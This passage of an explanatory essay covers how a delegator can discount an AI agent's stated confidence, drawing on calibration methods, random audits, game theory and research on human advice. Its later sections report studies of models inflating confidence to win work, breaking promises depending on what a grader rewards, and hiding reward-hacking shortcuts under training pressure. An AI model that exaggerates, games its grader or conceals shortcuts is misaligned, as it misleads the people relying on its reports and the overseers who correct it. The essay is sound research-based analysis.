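The straight line is a compromise for people with little data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for drawing a full calibration curve. With fewer cases, they consider it defensible to estimate only an intercept and a slope. Even 200 results are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Shen used 200 questions per test to look for a confidence level above which a model would, with 95% certainty, be wrong at most 10% of the time. Shen found no such level for any of the 22 combinations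 of model and test, although one model got 92% of the science questions right.

A regression fitted to very few outcomes can give absurd answers. Agent B, from the earlier example, reported 95% on six patches that worked and 90% on four that didn't. From these ten tasks, the regression would turn 95% into certain success and 90% into certain failure. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a safeguard in John Platt's original method. With $N_+$ successes and $N_-$ failures, each success counts as $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ instead of 1, and each failure as $1/(N_-+2)$ instead of 0. Agent B's 95% then becomes 88%, and its 90% becomes 17%.

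The engineer can also pull a small sample towards the success rate for similar tasks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, do this for the reusable instructions that agents follow, and the formula works equally well for an agent's success rate:

$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{\text{prior successes}+\text{observed successes}}{\text{prior tasks}+\text{observed tasks}}.$$

Suppose the agent succeeds on 40% of similar tasks, and the engineer counts that rate as four successes in ten tasks. If the agent then succeeds on its first five tasks of a new kind, its raw rate is 100%, which would justify skipping the check. The pulled rate, which includes those ten tasks, is $(4+5)/(10+5)$, or 60%, so she should keep checking. After 45 successes in 50 tasks, the raw rate is 90% but the pulled rate is 82%, just under her cut-off of 83%, so whether she checks still depends on the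 starting assumption. After 180 successes in 200 tasks, the pulled rate is 88%, and either rate would justify skipping the check.

Pulling a raw success rate toward a prior can make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues show that with a prior of one success and one failure, and five observed outcomes, the pulled rate has a lower expected squared error than the raw rate if the true rate is between about 13% and 87%, and a higher one outside that range.

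The engineer should be equally cautious about the slope, $w$. Until she has at least a few dozen outcomes, she can set $w$ to zero and use the pulled success rate alone. A negative $w$ would mean the agent fails more often when it is more confident, but in a short log it is probably due to chance, and she should treat it as zero.

She also has to decide which tasks count as similar. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that a single intercept and slope can fit some kinds of code revision badly, and proposes fitting them separately for clusters of similar cases. But every split leaves fewer outcomes in each group. A sensible compromise is to start with broad groups, such as bug fixes and new features, and split a group only when results within it clearly differ.

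### When to start again

A discount applies only to the agent and the kind of work it was measured on. Shen compared temperature corrections on 14 combinations of model and test. A single correction for all of them left an average calibration error of 0.157, and a separate correction for each test left 0.155. A separate correction for each model on each test reduced the error to 0.072. Shen also applied confidence thresholds meant to keep errors under 20% on science questions to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by between 1 and 31 percentage points.

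Those were small models answering multiple-choice questions. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied coding agents, using a separate program that predicts from an agent's steps whether it will succeed. Cao applied the program to agents it hadn't been trained on. Its errors usually differed little between two such agents, with a median difference of 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. But it persistently overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. So an old discount may suit a new agent, but the engineer can't assume it will.

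She should start a new log whenever the provider replaces the model, someone changes the agent's tools or instructions, or she gives it a new kind of task. She can use the old success rate as the prior, weighted as if it came from only a few tasks, and she should check all of the agent's early work after the change.

Some changes are unannounced, so she should also compare recent results with the discounted estimates. Suppose the discounted estimate was 60% for each of the last 20 tasks, and only 5 succeeded instead of the expected 12. If the estimates were right, a result that bad would happen less than once in 500 times.

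If nothing so drastic has happened, she can re-estimate $b$ regularly and leave $w$ alone. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested this on predictions of survival after a lung transplant, with about 456 patients per quarter. Re-estimating all 15 of the model's parameters every quarter gave a Brier score of 0.118, no better than never updating. Re-estimating only the intercept gave a better score, 0.113, and re-estimating the slope as well made no further difference.

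### Outcomes seen only for delegated tasks

In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decisions they are meant to improve.

As a result, the engineer can correct a discount that is too small more easily than one that is too large. If it is too small, she delegates too much, sees the failures and lowers her estimates. If it is too large, she keeps the tasks and doesn't learn how the agent would have done on them. With the invented discount, she does every task reported below 93.5% herself. A better version of the agent might succeed on 70% of the tasks it reports at 90%, and she would never find out.

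Her own judgement can also distort the log. Suppose half of her tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. She can tell them apart and delegates only the easy ones, but doesn't record why. The success rate in the log is then 80%, but a colleague who relied on it to delegate all the tasks would get a rate of 50%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about judges, who may know things about a case that aren't in the data.

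Reweighting the log often can't fix this, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Giving more weight to rare kinds of task doesn't help with a kind she has never delegated.

She can remedy this by randomly delegating a few tasks she would otherwise keep and checking the results. On average, a trial leaves her $c+v-pe$ worse off than doing the task herself. For a task with a 43% chance of success, that loss is 2.8, compared with a payoff of 60. Even if the agent were certain to fail, the loss would be only 20. She should run trials only where she can check the work before it takes effect.

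A delegator who tries some low-confidence tasks has to choose them at random, with a known probability, so that she can correct for the selection. Suppose that 100 tasks come in. She delegates the 60 for which the agent reports high confidence, and 36 succeed. She also delegates a random one in ten of the other 40, and one of those four succeeds. Her raw success rate is 37 out of 64, or 58%. But each of the four sampled tasks represents ten, so the one success counts as ten, and her estimate for all 100 tasks is $(36+10)/100$, or 46%.

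She can run fewer trials as she learns more. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a rule for "apple tasting", the problem of learning to spot bad apples when the only way to check an apple is to bite it. The rule is to taste a bad-looking apple with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$, where $m$ is the number of mistakes so far and $t$ is the number of apples tasted. With three mistakes, the probability is 40% after 25 tastings and 20% after 100.

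Some checks should always be random, rather than all aimed at the kinds of task where the agent went wrong before. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation, with about 100 checks on 4,000 records and a deliberately hidden change in the results. Checks aimed at past errors gave a typical error of 0.066, while uniformly random checks gave 0.058. Aimed checks can work well while the agent's weaknesses stay the same.

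### Failures that nobody notices

The method assumes that the engineer eventually learns whether a delegated task succeeded, but often she doesn't. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields over long simulated workflows. By the end, even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content through rare but severe errors that nothing in the workflow flagged. Accepting a result doesn't prove that the task succeeded either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of bug fixes by coding agents, concludes that a merged change is not enough evidence of quality.

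This objection is serious because missed failures enter the log as successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and the engineer notices half of its failures. Her log shows an 85% success rate, which is above her 83% cut-off, so she stops checking when she should continue, and then notices even fewer failures. The slope can also be wrong. If she looks less closely at work the agent was confident about, she misses more of the failures in that work, and high confidence looks more informative than it is.

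Random checks of the work that she would otherwise accept unseen can correct the log. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give an estimate that stays unbiased even if the first verdict on each task is often wrong:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(y_i-m_i)\right].$$

Here $m_i$ is the first verdict on task $i$, $\varphi_i$ is the probability that she would check the task, $R_i$ is 1 if she checked it and 0 if not, and $y_i$ is the result of the check. Suppose 100 delegated tasks all look successful, so every $m_i$ is 1. She gives each task a 10% chance of being checked, ends up checking ten, and finds three failures. Each failure represents ten among the 100 tasks, so the estimated success rate is 70% instead of 100%.

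Ten checks give only a rough estimate, since three failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Ruling out a lower failure rate takes more checks, and the engineer would need 47 in a row without a failure to be 95% sure that the agent meets the stricter cut-off of 94%.

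Using another AI to judge every result is cheaper, but its mistakes can depend on the task. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges of web agents, which recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected a judge's verdicts with a single pair of error rates, and the estimated success rates were still off by up to 25 percentage points. Random human checks cut the largest bias to less than 0.3 points. The engineer can therefore use a judge's verdicts as the $m_i$ in the formula, as long as she keeps checking some tasks herself. The estimate applies only to the agent as it was during those checks, so she has to start again after a model update.

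Random checks reveal only the failures the engineer finds. Because she makes few of these checks, she can be much more thorough than in everyday work. She can also recheck old tasks, since some faults take time to appear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code changes for 90 days after they were merged and recorded which ones people reversed, and she could update her log in the same way.

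If even a thorough check would miss the failures, she can't estimate the discount. Checking wouldn't help with the task either, so she can only do the work herself or delegate it without checking. At the costs used here, delegating without checking requires a 70% chance of success, or 85% if a failure costs a further 100, and she would have no record showing that the agent reaches either figure.

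## What changes if the agent gains from being trusted?

A discount fitted to past reports is reliable only if the agent keeps reporting in the same way. An agent that gains from getting the work may change how it reports. Suppose the engineer announces that she delegates only tasks for which the agent reports confidence above 93.5%. The agent then has a reason to report 94% on tasks it used to report at 80%. If it does, her old discount would leave her overestimating its chances of success.

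Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the sender faces no direct penalty for a false message. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows more than the receiver, whose action affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges its information falls in.

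For example, suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the agent wants the engineer's estimate to be 10 points too high. If she took exact figures at face value, an agent with a 50% chance would report 60%. She can, however, believe a choice between "below 30%" and "above 30%", which she reads as 15% and 65%, the midpoints of those ranges. An agent with a 30% chance would like her to believe 40%, which is equally far from both midpoints. Agents with lower chances prefer the first report, and agents with higher chances prefer the second. If the agent wanted her estimate to be 25 points too high, she could learn nothing from any report.

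An agent that gains from getting the task, regardless of its chances of success, is a harder case because it will report whatever confidence gets it the task. Its reports can still be somewhat informative if the engineer thinks the agent might be honest, or if it has a reputation to protect.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues, whose delegation cut-off appeared earlier, study this harder case with their Confidence Game. The game has two rounds, with one task in each. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports one of those two numbers, and the user either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent collects a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

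The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. With high ability, 80% of tasks are easy for the agent; with low ability, only 20% are. The user revises both beliefs after each report, and again after seeing a result, which she sees only if she delegated. In the version that Arghal and colleagues tested, a completed task is worth 100 to her, doing it herself costs 50, and the fee is 10, so she should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%.

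In the second round a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports 85% on every task if that wins the work. The report can still be worth acting on. Suppose half of all agents are honest and half have high ability, independently of honesty. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, and agents report 85% on all of them. Strategic agents also report 85% on 25 of the 50 hard tasks. Two thirds of the high reports are then true, so a stated 85% means a 62% chance of success, just enough to justify delegating. If only 30% of agents were honest, a stated 85% would mean a 56% chance, and the user would do better to do every task herself. Every agent in this model knows its own chances exactly, so the whole discount comes from dishonesty.

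Honest reporting by everyone can't last in this game. If the user expected every report to be true, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report 85%, collect the fee, and lose none of her trust if the task failed.

### When inflating pays, and when playing down pays

In the first round, a strategic agent with a hard task has to weigh two fees. If it reports 85%, it gets the first fee, but it will fail 85% of the time, and a failure may cost it the second. If it reports 15%, it gives up the first fee and keeps the user's trust. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent puts on the first round and $1-\delta$ the weight on the second. When one failure would lose the user's trust, inflating every hard task is the best response if

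$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta),$$

which means a weight of more than 46% on the first round. A more patient agent inflates only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop entirely, because the user would then go back to reading failures as bad luck and inflating would be safe again.

If the user's trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent should inflate its stated confidence every time, however patient it is. A user who forgives failures because of an agent's good record therefore makes it safer for a strategic agent to exaggerate.

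An agent could also play down an easy task by reporting 15%. This helps the agent only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make that difficult, because they report every easy task at 85%. If the user believes that a share $h$ of agents are honest, she must also expect strategic agents to report 85% on a larger share of hard tasks than of easy ones, with a gap of at least $h/(1-h)$. That gap can't exceed 1, so under-reporting can help an agent only if the user believes that at most half of agents are honest.

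### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so it didn't have to estimate it. They varied the user's starting beliefs and the weight on the first round to create 100 situations, and collected about 4,000 reports.

The model reported 85% confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. In situations where a strategic agent should, in theory, overstate its confidence on every hard task, the model did so on 72%. It didn't do so more often because it underestimated both the user's willingness to delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted users better might overstate its confidence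 more often.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Across five versions, the model inflated its confidence on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the headline figure comes from the version with the least inflation.

The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions, and it had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered each question twice, once when asked plainly and once as a player in the game.

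| 1,088 pairs of answers | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (the difference between them) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right, minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from the model getting more answers wrong and only about a third from higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues tried several variations of the prompt but couldn't explain the drop in accuracy. The doubling is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exaggeration than it first appears.

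Stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is more worrying for a delegator. The gap in confidence between the two halved in the game, where 56% of reports were exactly 100%. A discount learned from the plain answers would also have failed. With the costs in the earlier login-service example, the engineer could skip checking work with an 87% chance of success but should check work with a 74% chance. Here, both would carry the same stated confidence.

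### How much scepticism can recover

A user who knows that some agents exaggerate can discount their reports, but this recovers at most part of what she loses. In the earlier example, where half of agents are honest and half have high ability, doing every task herself is worth 50 per task. If all agents reported honestly, she could delegate only the easy tasks and average 62.5. When strategic agents inflate their confidence on every hard task, she averages 51.25, which removes 90% of the gain from having an agent. Discounting recovers none of that loss in this case, because she can't tell which high reports are true, and delegating on a stated 85% is still her best choice.

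If only 30% of agents are honest, a user who believes every report gets 46.75, which is less than the 50 she would get with no agent. A sceptical user can ignore the reports and get 50, recovering 3.25 of the 15.75 that the believing user loses compared with honest reporting.

Arghal and colleagues did the same accounting over two rounds, using the model's measured behaviour in the first. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of the gains that honest reporting would have given her. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer carried. She could have recovered the other 29% if she had known how strategic agents report and had accurate beliefs about how many agents were honest and able.

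Scepticism can hurt a user who lacks accurate beliefs about the agents. If every agent is strategic but more than 73% have high ability, a user who knows how they report can do worse than one who believes them, because she turns away agents that would usually have succeeded. When every agent is strategic, a user who believes them is better off than with no agent if more than 64% have high ability, and worse off if fewer do.

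These percentages come from a model of delegation and don't estimate what real users lose. The user was a formula that updates beliefs perfectly. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents inflate everything in the second. They tested one AI model, now well over a year old, and told it in the prompt that it was strategic, that its report need not be true, and that it should maximise its fees. So the 56% describes a model that was asked to pursue fees and doesn't show how often a model exaggerates without being asked.

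Two rounds also give the user little chance to catch an exaggerating agent. A delegator with a long log has a better chance, but small exaggerations still take many outcomes to detect. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many.

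### Paying the agent for accuracy

Another approach is to make honesty pay. A proper scoring rule is a payment, based on the report and the outcome, that gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting what it believes. The Brier score works this way when used as a fine. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success and pays the squared difference between its report and the outcome. If it reports 40%, its expected fine is

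$$0.4\times(1-0.4)^2+0.6\times(0-0.4)^2 = 0.24.$$

If the agent believes 40% but reports 70%, its expected fine is $0.4\times0.3^2+0.6\times0.7^2=0.33$. The exaggeration raises the expected fine by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 by which the agent misreported. Any other false report would also raise it.

The rule stops working once the agent also gains from the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park unless the forecaster says rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the owner of the indoor venue and might exaggerate the chance of rain, even if that makes the forecast less accurate. Boutilier proposes an extra payment to offset the forecaster's interest in the decision, but the mayor has to know how large that interest is.

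Lovén and Tarkoma instead change the approval rule. Say the engineer wants to approve tasks with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the same scale as the fine. If she approves every report of 40% or more, an agent with a 15% chance gains by claiming 40%, because the fine for that lie is only 0.0625. If she requires a report of at least 70%, an agent with a 40% chance just breaks even by claiming 70%, and agents with lower chances would lose by doing so. She then approves exactly the tasks she wanted, although many of the reports are false. She would still need to know what approval is worth to the agent.

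She would also need to score the agent on tasks she decides not to delegate, but those never produce a result. If she fines it only for delegated tasks, it can avoid every fine by reporting 0% and getting no work. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a subtler case. A forecaster predicts the chances of success for two options, and the decision-maker picks the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster would have an expected fine of 0.25 if the first option is picked and 0.19 if the second is, because the second outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore lower its expected fine by reporting the first option's chance as below 25%. The decision-maker then picks the worse option and never sees the result that would have exposed the lie.

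*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two known remedies. The first is for the decision-maker to take every option with some known probability, so that any forecast might be tested. The random trials described earlier, in which the engineer delegates a few tasks she would normally keep, serve the same purpose. But people may be unwilling to commit to choosing a bad option at random. The second remedy is to let the expert decide and reward it in proportion to how well things turn out. An agent that shared the losses from failure would want a task only when delegating it was good for the engineer too.

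Someone using a commercial agent can't usually fine it, but developers can build a scoring rule into training, which a later section covers. Another option is to change the incentives of the person reading the report. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, argue that displaying uncertainty is a move in a repeated game, because it shapes when users learn to accept an AI's output and when they learn to verify it. In their pilot study with 180 participants, users who got feedback on every item and a score for their own decisions verified more and blindly accepted wrong recommendations about half as often. The AI's reporting stayed fixed, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would respond by exaggerating more.

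### Do deployed agents have a reason to exaggerate?

An AI model's provider usually earns more when people delegate more, though the model itself doesn't collect a fee. Training can also reward a model for looking successful. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from a confident claim of finished work, training rewards the model for making the claim.

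*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They further trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which those preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

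A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it was told the grader rewarded. The promise was about how to do the work, and the researchers didn't measure stated confidence. Both versions came from a run without safety training, so released models may behave better.

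Penalising dishonest behaviour can backfire if the penalty affects what a model admits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model used words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly) 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

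This was a small run, not part of any released model, and it concerned private reasoning rather than reports to users. But delegators can create similar pressure. A team that marks an agent down whenever it admits a gap, and accepts work that mentions none, rewards the agent for not mentioning gaps. If the provider trains on those ratings, later versions may admit fewer gaps without doing better work. The team should save its worst ratings for work in which the agent hid gaps.

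None of these studies shows that a deployed agent exaggerates to win work. The coding agents described earlier were badly overconfident without any stated reward for being trusted, so ordinary misjudgement could explain much of the overconfidence delegators see. The engineer can still take some simple precautions. She can ask for the estimate without mentioning her cut-off, or get it from a separate agent that won't do the task. She should fit her discount to reports made under the conditions in which she will use it. She can also look for reports that bunch just above her cut-off. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, every agent whose true chance lies between 40% and the 70% bar reports exactly 70%, and honest reports would be unlikely to cluster this way.

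## What does research on human advisers and older automation show?

Most delegators judge an adviser's confidence by feel rather than keeping a log and fitting a discount to it. Psychologists were studying how people do this long before AI agents existed. Researchers in aviation and other industries have also studied how people use automation that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong.

### Measuring the weight of advice

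The standard method is the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, gives a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, used this design to infer how much weight people gave to advice. The usual measure is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}.$$

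Suppose a judge guesses from a photograph that a person weighs 150 pounds. The adviser says 180, and the judge settles on 159. The judge has moved 9 of the 30 pounds towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means averaging the two estimates, and 1 means adopting the advice. The measure ignores direction, so a judge who moved away from the advice, to 141, would also score 0.3.

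People usually give advice too little weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and found that they favoured their own opinions. *Seeking advice* describes this underweighting as the most consistent finding in the field, and notes that averaging the estimates usually works better. If someone guesses from a photograph that a 165-pound person weighs 150 pounds, and an adviser says 180, averaging the two estimates gives exactly the right answer, while giving the advice a weight of 0.3 gives 159, which is 6 pounds too low. Adding advisers helps less than it should, because people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them (Yaniv, 2012).

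One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's. Another is that caution is a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but that trusting too easily outside them can do serious harm.

Whether a low weight is a mistake depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a bug, and the agent reports 90%. Averaging the two would give 65%. But for the agent with the invented record from earlier, a stated 90% meant a 43% chance of success. To move from 40% to 43%, the engineer should give the report a weight of 3/50, or 0.06, so even someone who usually underweights advice could easily give it too much.

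### Why confident advisers are persuasive

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, were among the first to find that confidence makes advisers more persuasive. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the confident advisers in such early studies were often also more accurate, so the people they advised may have been right to follow them.

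Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, varied advisers' confidence while keeping their number of correct predictions equal. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated. The other always predicted the same direction as the first but with 15 points more confidence, for example 80% instead of 65%. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought the adviser had made.

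Sah and colleagues suggest a reason for this that doesn't depend on people being impressed by confidence. Both advisers predicted the right direction for 18 of 24 stocks, and in those 18 cases the overconfident adviser was closer to the outcome. Someone comparing them stock by stock would therefore prefer the overconfident adviser 18 times out of 24. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, a forecast of 80% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 65% whenever the stock rises, but its expected Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.23) because it is much further off when the stock falls. An engineer who compares two agents one task at a time can make the same mistake.

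### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Errors can reverse the credibility advantage that confidence gives. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In the one summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants read about two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) conclude that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence about how well the two match.

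Participants in these experiments got that evidence without any effort. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when getting it takes effort. In their first study, 184 people estimated people's weights from ten photographs that showed only the head and shoulders. The researchers told them that their adviser had seen the whole body. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong by 20 to 40 pounds every time, and stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

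Participants gave the confident but wrong adviser the lowest credibility rating, 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the unsure adviser who was equally wrong. But the weight they gave the advice depended on accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference. Over the first five photographs, that weight averaged 0.85 for the accurate advisers and 0.50 for the inaccurate ones, so people still moved halfway, on average, towards advisers who were wrong every time. Even free and immediate feedback didn't make people ignore bad advice, though the average includes the first photograph, when nobody had yet seen an error.

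The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, a second group did not, and a third could buy the information.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
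| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people moved their estimates almost all the way to a confident adviser's, but they rated confident advisers at only 3.5 for credibility. Participants who knew that their confident adviser had been right rated that adviser at 4.4 but gave the advice no more weight. A survey of delegators' trust in an agent could therefore badly underestimate how much they rely on it.

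People who could buy feedback did so 22% of the time. Declining was often sensible, because feedback cost one lottery ticket when the most anyone could earn on a photograph was two, and it arrived too late to help with that photograph. More worryingly, people with a confident adviser bought feedback less often, an average of 0.6 times out of five, compared with 1.6 for people with an unsure adviser. Confidence had nothing to do with accuracy in this experiment, and the people with confident advisers most needed to find that out.

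### Misuse and disuse of automation

Automation researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse" (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out these terms in 1997.

Sieck and Arkes (2005) give an example of disuse. Participants judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that classified 77% of them correctly. They rarely looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. In the first two experiments, telling participants how they had done didn't reduce their overconfidence. In the third, more detailed feedback on their calibration reduced it, and they then used the equation more and made better judgements.

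Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, observed misuse. Their participants could inspect a road for potholes themselves or leave it to a drone. In bad weather, an indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable, and people would have done better inspecting the road themselves. Participants who got only the indicator kept relying on the drone. Those who also got a prompt when they seemed to be trusting it too much were better at telling potholes from clear road in the bad weather. But in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, telling people to slow down and check carefully did not improve their use of the advice.

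John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should match what the automation can do. They also argued that trust should rise and fall with differences in capability, which they called resolution. If an engineer trusts an agent equally on every task, that trust has no resolution, just as Agent A's reports had no discrimination.

People can quickly adjust their trust to match a machine's reliability if they can see its errors. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants watched videos of an automated driving system that was right 70%, 80% or 95% of the time. Nobody told them the figure, but they trusted the 95% system more than the others. The researchers had first led some participants to trust the system too much, and these participants corrected themselves after about two videos.

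### Alarms that state a likelihood

An alarm is a confidence report with two levels, and many alarms are false even when the sensor is good. Suppose a fault is present in 100 of 10,000 readings, and the sensor sounds an alarm for 95% of the faults and 5% of the normal readings. It will give 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real. People respond more slowly to alarms like these or ignore them.

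A likelihood alarm splits the signal into grades, such as "potentially too high" and "too high". In the example, "too high" might cover 70 faults and 50 normal readings, so it would be real 58% of the time. "Potentially too high" might cover 25 faults and 445 normal readings, so it would be real only 5% of the time. An operator short of time can deal with the higher grade first. But she may stop responding to the lower grade, and would then miss 25 of the 95 faults that the sensor found.

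The evidence on automated systems that signal their certainty is mixed. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, some studies found that graded alarms improved people's responses. Other studies gave people an aid for judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and found no benefit from stating the aid's certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage.

### Pilots and the icing aid

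The clearest success comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. The diagnosis matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a related study with 27 pilots, an accurate icing aid improved pilots' handling of the aircraft, but when the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest when the aid recommended actions instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

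McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an automated aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its confidence in the current case, on a graph that Taylor says showed both the present level and the trend over time. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls due to ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

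Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the improvement came from knowing when the aid was more or less likely to be right. This supports the earlier argument that a delegator who already knows an agent's success rate gains most from discrimination. But Tatasciore and colleagues recount that many of the pilots reported rejecting the aid's advice whenever its confidence was low. That can easily backfire. If there are two possible responses and low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who always does the opposite is right only 40% of the time.

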